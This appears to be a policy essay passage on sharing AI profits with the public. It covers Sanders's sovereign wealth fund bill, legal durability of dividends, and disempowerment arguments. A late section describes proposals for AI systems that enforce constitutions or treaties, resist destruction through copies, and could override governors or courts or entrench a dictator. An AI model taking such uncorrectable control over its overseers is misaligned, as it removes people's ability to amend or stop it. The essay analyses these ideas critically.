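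### Sanders's bill

U.S. Senator Sanders introduced a much larger plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18. It would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from powerful AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each would issue enough new shares to give the government half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so its owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever the company later issued shares to staff or investors, it would have to issue the same number to the government. A company such as Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses.

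Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would create an AI sovereign wealth fund that his office values at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The table compares this with the smaller stakes under discussion, assuming 340 million Americans and a yearly payout of 5%, the rate in Sanders's bill. The 2% stake is an illustration from Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

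| Public stake | Value | Per American | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 2% of a company worth $3 trillion | $60 billion | $176 | $9 |
| 5% of all the companies Sanders's bill would cover | $700 billion | $2,060 | $103 |
| 50% of those companies | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |

Sanders's office has talked of paying every American $1,000 a year. That would use nearly all of the 5%, although the bill also lists health care, education and housing as uses for the money.

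The source of the cash is also unclear. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell its shares, so unless the managers chose to sell, the money would have to come from company dividends. The government would own half the shares, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is more than the nearly $600 billion that the Congressional Research Service reports would be invested in AI in the United States in 2026. Half the votes would also not be enough to force the companies to pay such dividends.

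Even if the cash were there, nobody would be entitled to it. The bill authorises Congress to appropriate the 5% each year, which in American budgeting means that Congress may spend the money but doesn't have to. A later Congress could end the payments by leaving them out of a spending law. The bill also sets no amount per person, whereas Alaska's dividend began with a formula, so Congress could give all the money to hospitals and schools without breaking the original law.

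Sanders tried to keep presidents from controlling the fund. Seven commissioners serving five-year terms would manage it, with no more than four from one party. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down a similar limit on dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court now requires officials who use executive power to answer to the president. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from dismissal because of the Fed's history.

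Sanders's commissioners could argue that they would vote shares as any investor does, without using executive power. But they would also put directors on company boards to promote worker welfare and public safety, which looks a lot like regulation. If the commissioners lost their protection from removal, a new president could dismiss all seven on the first day, though the Senate would still have to approve their successors. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could restrain presidents in other ways, for example by requiring a supermajority of commissioners for important decisions. Sanders's bill doesn't require one. It also doesn't stagger the terms, so if the first seven commissioners started together, their terms would all end five years later.

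Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won the midterm elections in November, but bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his. Trump could veto it until January 2029. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he supported public ownership but not at 50%, according to Fortune (2026).

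### Jobs, foreign funds and accounts for children

Other proposals would share money without sharing ownership. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill to tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. The money would pay for work in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. A later Congress could repeal the tax or spend the money on something else.

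The New York state legislator Alex Bores has proposed an "AI Dividend", and the British Labour MP Liam Byrne has proposed a public fund. The British government already has a £500 million AI fund, but it exists to back start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, not to pay citizens. An ordinary act of Parliament could end any such British fund.

Trump accounts are the one scheme already in American law that gives people assets in their own names. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 through 2028, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track the American stock market, and the child normally cannot withdraw any before the year they turn 18. A later government could stop the deposits, as Britain's did with its Child Trust Funds. It would not need a vote to do so, because the deposits end with children born in 2028.

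### What one Congress can promise for the next

Congress can repeal any law that an earlier Congress passed, even one with a clause meant to prevent repeal. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up a board to control the cost of Medicare, the health programme for the elderly. Under the Act, Congress could abolish the board only by a special resolution, introduced by February 1, 2017 and passed by three-fifths of each house. Members introduced resolutions in time, but Congress never passed one. In February 2018 it abolished the board in an ordinary budget law, which the House passed with 240 votes, fewer than the 261 needed for three-fifths of its members.

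A transfer of property is harder to undo. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres to land companies for $500,000, after the companies had bribed many of its members. Georgians voted the members out, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. But in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) the Supreme Court protected people who had since bought some of the land in good faith. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a legislature can repeal an earlier legislature's laws, but held that it cannot take back land that already belongs to someone.

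A yearly dividend would not get this protection. In *Flemming v. Nestor*, the 1960 case about the deported pensioner, five of the nine justices held that workers have no "accrued property rights" in Social Security. They thought Congress needed room to adapt the programme as conditions changed, and the 1935 Act had reserved Congress's right to amend or repeal any part of it. The government may not take away someone's benefit for a wholly arbitrary reason, but it can reduce everyone's benefits. Citizens would have no stronger claim to next year's AI dividend, whereas they could go to court to protect shares held in their own names.

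The same protection of property is an obstacle to Sanders's bill. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. One dispute would be over what kind of tax it is. Congress must divide a "direct" tax, such as a tax on owning land, among the states by population. Doing this with a tax on AI shares would produce absurd results because shareholders are not spread evenly. Income taxes are exempt from that rule, and so are excises, which are taxes on activities. Sanders calls his tax an excise on AI activity, but a court might decide that it is a direct tax on owning a company.

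The other dispute would be over compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of the crop it made them hand over. Shareholders would say their shares are like the raisins. The government could reply that all taxes take property without payment, and that it would be receiving new shares, not taking anyone's existing ones.

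Nobody can be sure who would win, and a ruling might take years. If the companies won after the payments had begun, the government would have to return the shares to their former owners, as in earlier reversals, but this time by court order.

### Three designs under strain

Suppose Congress found a lawful way to share AI profits and had three options. It could tax AI companies and pay everyone $1,000 a year, put $7 trillion of AI shares in a public fund that paid out 5% a year, or divide the same shares among accounts in people's own names, worth about $20,600 each. The table shows what would happen to one person if a new government ended the scheme after five years, or if AI shares fell by a quarter and stayed there. It assumes that share prices are otherwise steady and that nobody sells.

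| Design | A new government ends it after five years | AI shares fall by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dividend from taxes | Has received $5,000 and gets no more | Still due $1,000, if Congress can find the money |
| Public fund | Has received about $5,150; the shares may survive | Yearly payment falls from $1,030 to $770 |
| Individual accounts | Keeps $20,600 | Account falls to about $15,450 |

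Individual accounts hold up best against a hostile government, followed by a fund. A government that only redirected the fund's payout would leave the shares for a later government to use, though it could also sell them, as Sweden's did. But if deposits into the accounts stopped, children born afterward would get nothing, as in Britain. Adults might also sell their shares early and at low prices, as many Russians did with their vouchers. Locking the accounts until retirement would prevent early sales, but would do little for someone who lost a job to AI at 40.

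A large fall in AI shares is plausible. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. How quickly such a fall reduced people's payments would depend on how the fund calculated them. Sanders's bill uses the fund's average value over the same fiscal year, so Congress couldn't know the exact amount until the year was over. If prices fell by a quarter in the last two months of that year and stayed there, that year's payment would drop by about 3%, and the next would be a quarter below the original amount. With a five-year average, payments would instead drop by about 5% of the original amount each year for five years.

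Trump accounts would soften the fall because they hold shares in many industries. But eight technology companies make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If those eight fell by a quarter and the rest stayed flat, the index would lose about 10%. The time left to wait for a recovery would range from 17 years for an infant to almost none for a 17-year-old.

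Futurism criticised OpenAI's fund for tying people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. But ownership could work as insurance. If AI does most people's work, AI companies should be worth a great deal just when people need another source of income. If AI disappoints and the shares collapse, most people should still have their wages.

The insurance could fail if AI put many people out of work while competition between AI companies kept profits low. It could also fail if unemployed workers spent less and defaulted on their debts, which would lower share prices. The Congressional Research Service describes the spread of such losses as a theoretical risk, and as of July 2026 it had found no evidence of widespread disruption to jobs. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy, as OpenAI suggests, would be less vulnerable to low profits at AI companies, though not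 to a general slump.

### Whether the state can regulate what it owns

A government that owns AI shares profits from letting AI companies grow. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that managers of a fund holding Nvidia shares would push for chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. It points out that Norway's oil fund owns shares in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener. Norway is a weak test of Sanders's plan, since its fund usually owns only a few percent of a company, too little to force a change.

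The federal government already gains from AI companies' success by taxing corporate profits at 21%, and owning 5% of OpenAI would add little to that. But if AI shares rose 10%, a $7 trillion fund would gain $700 billion, about a seventh of what the federal government collects in a year.

Under Sanders's bill, the fund's directors could put safety or workers ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it. But people who received $1,030 a year from AI shares would still have a reason both to defend the fund, which helps it last, and to oppose any safety rule that lowered share prices. Union veterans' pensions did not create this conflict, because the payments did not depend on further wars.

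A stake in only one company also raises the problem of favouritism. As Axios noted, the government would have a financial interest in OpenAI when it decided whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. The plan for every developer to give 5% would avoid this if the other developers agreed. American Action Forum calls Sanders's plan "an end to AI competition". The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate rival companies, but that rule might be hard to follow for an owner with half the votes in all of them.

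The AI companies may also want something in return. Tom's Hardware linked OpenAI's offer to a delay Washington had imposed on one of the company's models a few days earlier. The delay can't have prompted the idea, because the talks had begun a year before, but it may have made the offer more urgent. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move". A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that Altman might want government contracts or Trump's friendship.

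Shares given for selfish reasons would be worth just as much, but the government might give up something to get them, such as a tough regulator or a higher tax. Handing over the shares all at once would be safer. If the companies gave shares every year in return for favourable treatment, they could stop once they no longer needed that treatment, much as support for displaced workers lapsed once trade negotiators had less use for it.

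Control of public stakes also passes to whoever wins the next election. The Cato Institute (2026), an early critic on the right, argued that once Washington owns parts of companies, the parties can only fight over who uses that power. By October progressives were considering how to use the stakes for their own goals, with the 2028 election in mind, as Mueller reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026). This rivalry might protect the shares, since each party would hope to control them next, but it does not protect a payment to households.

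### The case against making it permanent

Voters could protect a public share of AI profits from ordinary politics, most securely with a constitutional amendment. Georgia's land sale is a good reason to hesitate, because legal protection can also preserve a corrupt deal. The legislators who sold the land had taken bribes, and voters wanted the sale undone, but the Supreme Court upheld the buyers' title.

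AI companies also have a lot of influence over any terms Congress might agree to now. Sanders told reporters that it was hard to talk to the companies because they had "a gun at our heads", meaning the money they can spend to defeat candidates. If the Constitution guaranteed the public 5%, the companies could treat 5% as the most they would ever owe. A later generation that thought 20% was fair would then need another amendment.

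Nobody knows yet what AI companies will be worth. The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with the American canal mania of the 1830s and the British railway mania of the 1840s, both of which ended badly for investors. A constitutional right to income from canal companies would have been worth little to Americans by 1900. In some years, a government may also need the income from a public stake for something more urgent, such as a war or a pandemic.

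But leaving the matter open favours the people who own AI shares now. The Constitution already protects their property, while a public share created only by ordinary law would depend on legislators' goodwill each year. The objection is strongest against permanently fixing the amount of future payments. It is much weaker against protecting shares that members of the public already own, since courts do that for every other shareholder.

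Legislators could also slow a reversal without forbidding it. Sweden's parliament can change the constitution by voting twice for the same text, with a general election between the votes. A similar rule for an AI fund would give recipients a chance to vote before they lost anything. Congress could not bind later Congresses to such a rule by ordinary law, as the fate of the Medicare board shows, so even this rule would require a constitutional amendment in the United States. A state could write the rule into its own constitution, but a state fund could not claim shares in every AI company in the country.

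## Whether AI weakens the pressure to keep promises

Even a constitutional amendment protects people only if someone makes officials obey it. The Fifteenth Amendment stayed in the Constitution while southern states shut black men out of elections. Several writers on AI fear that most people will end up in a similarly weak position, because governments and companies will no longer need them.

One argument is that powerful people keep promises to those who can withhold something valuable, such as labour, taxes, military service or votes. AI lowers the value of most of these, because machines can do the work and taxes on their owners can pay for the state. It also enriches its owners, who would gain most from breaking the promise. On this view, any promise made once this has happened will be weak, so people should get a share of ownership while they still have something to bargain with.

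*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's account of elites who feared revolt, and adds that unrest also stopped their factories. If robots ran the factories, strikes would not stop production, and Carvalho thinks the rich would have no incentive to support a basic income. He is exploring an unlikely catastrophe, not predicting one.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Most governments build schools because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Governments that live on oil money have less need for an educated population, and many neglect their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that does not depend on anyone's greed. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, where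 they can refuse an order. As AI takes over these roles, governments can roll back people's rights more easily, and competition with other states pushes them to keep automating. Elections might continue but have less and less effect on what governments do.

### How much AI would have to do

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled after AI had replaced much human work but not nearly all of it, people would keep their economic leverage. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, labour's share of national income stays stable while AI is only a tool. Once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income goes to the owners of computers and robots, because these become the scarcest input to production.

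Ownership of such assets is far more concentrated than earning power. Growiec and his co-authors cite US figures on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Income before redistribution is at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and ownership of listed shares above 0.9.

Labour's share of national income has not collapsed so far. Kulveit and his co-authors put it at about 60% in the United States for over a century. Carvalho, however, writes that it fell dramatically as manufacturing moved abroad and unions weakened, which shows that owners could gain ground well before AI. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and others that found AI development lowers labour's share across European regions. But the Congressional Research Service had found no widespread disruption to American jobs by July 2026, so the claim that people are losing their economic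 leverage is mostly a forecast, though a reasonable one if AI keeps improving.

### What happens to the threat of revolt

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the threat of revolt could disappear if a revolt destroyed enough capital. In the worked example, the poor are 80% of the population and have an income of 1 each, while average income is 5. If only 16% of the capital survived a revolt, instead of 40%, each poor person would still get 1, so the elite would not need to offer them anything.

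| Capital that survives a revolt | Income of each poor person after it | What the elite must offer, with a crisis one period in five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | The vote |
| 20% | 1.25 | Payments during crises |
| 16% or less | 1 or less | Nothing |

The elite can therefore stop offering lasting power well before it can stop paying. Payments during crises are enough once less than about 25% of the capital would survive.

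AI could reduce what rebels stand to win, for example if owners could switch off the software that makes a captured factory useful. It could also make revolts fail, whereas the original model assumes they always succeed. If 40% of the capital would survive a successful revolt and rebels would get nothing from a failed one, revolting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 40%. Carvalho describes research by Beraja and others which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the technology helped quell the unrest.

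But AI would also make revolt more attractive to the poor, because they would have less income to lose and more wealth to seize. Suppose automation halves the income of the poor from 1 to 0.5 and doubles average income from 5 to 10. A revolt would then leave the poor better off if more than 4% of the capital survived, instead of 16%. A poor, jobless majority in a very rich country could therefore be more dangerous than the workers it replaced, unless surveillance and armed robots improve faster than that wealth grows. This majority would also be cheaper to satisfy, since restoring its old income would cost 4% of the country's total income.

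### Being needed did not save the land

Planters in 1865 depended on freed people's labour far more than an automated economy would depend on anyone's. Southern states passed vagrancy laws to secure that labour, yet Sherman's settlers still lost their land. The planters' dependence may even have hurt the settlers, because a family with its own farm could refuse to work for a planter, which gave planters another reason to want the farms back.

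Carvalho uses feudalism, in which lords protected the peasants who worked their estates, as an example of the kind of bond between classes that AI would break. He acknowledges that feudalism was also a system of forced labour. An employer who needs workers can treat them well or stop them from leaving, and which is cheaper depends on whether the workers can move, vote or appeal to a court.

Governments have also kept promises to people whose labour they no longer needed. Congress made old age a qualification for a Union veteran's pension in 1907, when the men were too old to fight and many were too old to work. Retired Americans on Social Security cannot strike. Both groups could vote, and Social Security also has the support of workers who expect a pension themselves.

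The pessimists can use this last point as a partial answer. Workers pay for today's pensions partly because they will want their own, and that motive would weaken if few people worked. The veterans also lived in a country that needed other people's labour. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that it is hard to judge how much this dependence matters because it has never ended. Reconstruction shows that being needed isn't enough to protect a promise, but no country has yet been able to do without nearly everyone's labour.

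### Oil states as a preview

Oil states are the closest comparison. Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, using research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and from 1995 to 2014 both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

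Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats rulers faced. Oman's sultan built a welfare state because he feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such concessions last, because a ruler can return to repression when the danger passes, and AI surveillance would help him spot the next danger early.

Norway is a more hopeful example, because it already had a stable democracy and honest officials when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. The United States and Britain would also enter an AI boom with old democratic institutions. Alaska is less encouraging, because its voters have preserved the dividend but have not stopped politicians from cutting it.

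Drago and Laine reply that AI would be worse than oil. An oil state has some reason to educate its population because it still needs soldiers and officials and expects its wells to run dry. AI could do those jobs and would not run out. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

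### Votes, and the money against them

The most important difference from Reconstruction is probably that people who lose their jobs to AI keep their votes. Former slaves were about one American in eight, and they relied on northern taxpayers to pay for the soldiers who protected them. A national AI dividend would go to everyone, so its recipients could outvote its opponents without outside help.

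However, black people were a majority in South Carolina and Mississippi but lost the vote there once federal protection ended. A majority also needs police, judges and soldiers who will uphold an election result. Today those people vote and would receive the dividend themselves. Kulveit and his co-authors worry that AI will replace them too, so the order of events matters. If AI takes most office jobs before it runs the police and the army, a majority with a strong interest in sharing will still have working elections.

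Money could weaken the majority much sooner. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall just as demand for welfare rises, forcing governments to make a deal with AI companies to pay for basic services. The companies would then have a say in public spending. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that the enormous investment AI requires has already strengthened the technology industry's interest in capturing its regulators. It also finds that a majority of the public seems optimistic about AI's overall impact, although many people fear for their jobs. Optimistic voters may see little reason to demand a share of the gains. Senator Sanders's complaint about the companies' campaign money shows that some politicians already feel the pressure, but not how many votes in Congress the money has changed.

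In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 model, growth in the profits at stake is a greater danger than the workers' loss of leverage, unless that loss is so large that the owners can win without spending anything. In the earlier example, ten landowners spend 50 units on power and beat the workers four times out of five. If the workers' own power dropped by 20, the landowners would cut their spending to 30 and still win four times out of five, because winning more often would not be worth the extra spending. They would win more often if victory became more valuable or if each unit of spending bought more power. AI could cause both changes, by raising the profits at stake and by making persuasion and surveillance cheaper.

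Votes do not help people in countries without large AI companies. In Growiec and his co-authors' model, a country's own inequality is the same whether the profits go to foreigners or to AI systems that own themselves. A government can tax sales made in its territory, but Carvalho notes that an AI company could put its regional headquarters in a tax haven and charge its local branches for using its technology, leaving little profit to tax. Kenyans and Peruvians cannot vote in US elections. In this respect, they are closer to the Edisto committee's position than American workers are.

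### What sharing would cost as AI improves

Fast growth could make promised redistribution cheaper to deliver. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which some workers compete with AI, others build it and a third group does neither. As AI improves, its price falls, and so do the wages of workers who compete with it. The wages of those who build AI rise faster than the economy grows. Jackson and Kanik then ask what tax on the winners would compensate the losers.

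Whether AI weakens this pressure depends on the promise. Keeping displaced workers at their old standard of living needs a tax rate that rises at first and later falls, because the winners' incomes eventually grow much faster than the losers' wages shrink. If everyone is to gain equally, the rate keeps rising. The invented figures below show why, assuming equal numbers of winners and losers who all earn 50 before AI.

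| Stage | Loser's wage | Winner's wage | Tax on winners to restore the old wage | Tax on winners to share equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 70 | 14% | 21% |
| Middle | 20 | 120 | 25% | 42% |
| Late | 15 | 700 | 5% | 49% |

The pessimistic argument is therefore weaker for a modest promise than for an ambitious one. A guarantee of today's living standards would cost the winners very little in a rich future, so they would have little reason to fight it. A promise of equal shares would cost them more every year, and they would also have more money each year to fight it.

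Either promise is most at risk in the middle stage, because displaced workers have already lost a lot and the winners are not yet rich enough to make up those losses easily. Jackson and Kanik find that if one company has a monopoly on AI, its early profits are too small to compensate displaced workers, so the government must also tax the well-paid workers who benefit from AI. A pledge funded only from company profits, such as the Windfall Clause, could therefore pay out years after people needed the money.

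In this model, people work the same amount whatever the tax, and labour alone produces AI. In practice, high taxes might discourage some work. If most income went to the owners of machines, the government would have to tax those owners instead of workers, and they could move their money more easily than workers can move. The tax rate could still plausibly fall in that case, because the fall depends mainly on total income growing faster than the losses.

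Future income also has no former owner. The planters wanted back particular fields, where many of them had lived, whereas nobody has yet earned the profits that AI will make in 2040. A tax on part of the growth could leave everyone richer than they are now. But buyers of AI shares have already paid for those profits and would resist a later tax, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

### AI as an enforcer of promises

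AI might also make promises firmer, by enforcing them even when the recipients have no power. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains how, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. To make a constitution permanent, a world government, or a country that dominated all others, would build an AI that understood the constitution and had the goal of enforcing it. It would design every police and military machine to obey the constitution and to consult that AI in unclear cases. Copies in several places would protect the AI from destruction. Because the enforcing machines would learn and change over time, the government would regularly restart the original AI to check that they had kept their goals.

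MacAskill thinks a single country could do the same at home, and that two countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could inspect the other's machines. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a milder version, in which AI agents obey their government except where an order would violate a particular treaty. An AI that ran a country's dividend payments could similarly refuse orders that would violate the dividend law. In Acemoglu and Robinson's example, the elite could then credibly promise transfers in calm periods without extending the vote, because it could no longer stop the payments.

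Alaska's dividend shows how much power such a machine would need. After the governor's veto in 2016, a computer that only ran the dividend formula would have had about half the money the formula required. To pay the full dividend, the machine would have needed control of the state's money and the ability to override both the governor and the court that upheld his veto.

A machine that can enforce a good agreement can enforce a bad one just as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that "treaty bots" could enforce an agreement indefinitely even if both sides came to regret it. When the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's corrupt land sale, Americans could still have amended the Constitution to prevent another ruling like it. If machines enforced a public share as both a required payment and an upper limit, later voters could not raise it even by amending the Constitution.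 MacAskill also points out that the same methods could keep a dictator in power indefinitely.

Recipients would also have to trust a system that few of them could inspect. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses the same problem between great powers, which would struggle to verify that each other's AI was enforcing the deal. Ordinary citizens would find it even harder to check their own government's AI, and would need independent experts with access to it.

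Forethought considers several safeguards. The parties could agree to cancel the deal if a later AI model judged that it had been unwise from the start. Capping what each person could sign away, at 10% of their future claims for example, would make a mistake like the early sale of Russian vouchers cost them less. A deal could also have a fixed term. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But Forethought notes that if one side has become much stronger by the time of the review, the new terms will reflect that. A review date on an AI dividend would have the same weakness as an expiry date unless payments continued when the two sides failed to agree.

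### The case for acting early

The pessimists disagree about what to do but mostly agree on acting soon. Huang and Manning, in Noema, want people to own assets and have access to AI tools and training before most of the gains arrive. One of their examples is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans of the Second World War education, home loans and business loans. Like the Union pension law of 1862, it passed while the country still needed its soldiers.

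The public can still bargain by granting or withholding regulatory approval. Huang and Manning imagine a trucking company that wants to run driverless lorries and gives up some of its shares in return for approval, so that the drivers it replaces become part-owners. Once the lorries are on the road and the drivers have gone, the company has much less reason to agree to such a deal. Officials may approve something unsafe to get the shares, a risk that also applies to the offers AI companies have made to Washington.

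Uncertainty is another reason to act early. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning a race that will leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each side values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, which is two tenfold steps from both 1 and 10,000. An agreement to take 5,000 each is far better for both. Once one side has a better than 92% chance of winning, it will refuse an even split.

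AI companies that are unsure which of them will win could reason in the same way and put some of their shares in a common pool. Voters could also reason this way. A lawyer who doesn't know whether AI will take her job has good reason to support a dividend as insurance, but if she learns that her job is safe, she may see it only as a tax. The public as a whole has less bargaining power than China in Forethought's example, because it has no chance of winning the race itself.

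Acting early is also risky, since the public could accept too small a share or pay too much for one. Jackson and Kanik's result suggests that profits will be smallest when sharing is easiest to negotiate. That is a reason to take shares, which can grow in value, rather than wait for profits large enough to tax.

Early ownership would help most if AI took away people's bargaining power at work but left elections and courts intact. People could then defend their shares as the Beaufort families defended their farms. If AI made courts and voters powerless too, a government could seize small shareholdings as easily as it could cancel a dividend. If AI remained a tool, most people would still earn wages and need the shares less.

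Drago and Laine therefore want more than ownership. They argue in The Intelligence Curse that no arrangement is safe for people without power, however rich the society, and that developers should build technology that keeps people economically useful. They cite the shift from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots could dominate a battlefield. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became more equal. Developers can build tools that help a nurse or a mechanic do more, but a company that can sell a cheaper replacement for the whole job will usually be tempted to do so.

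Carvalho puts more weight on preventing a few companies from controlling AI, through competition policy, stronger democratic institutions and national AI systems. He thinks the release of the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made it more likely that small organisations could run powerful AI themselves. That would reduce the leading companies' profits and political influence. But it would not restore employers' need for workers, since a cheap model can replace an accountant as easily as an expensive one.
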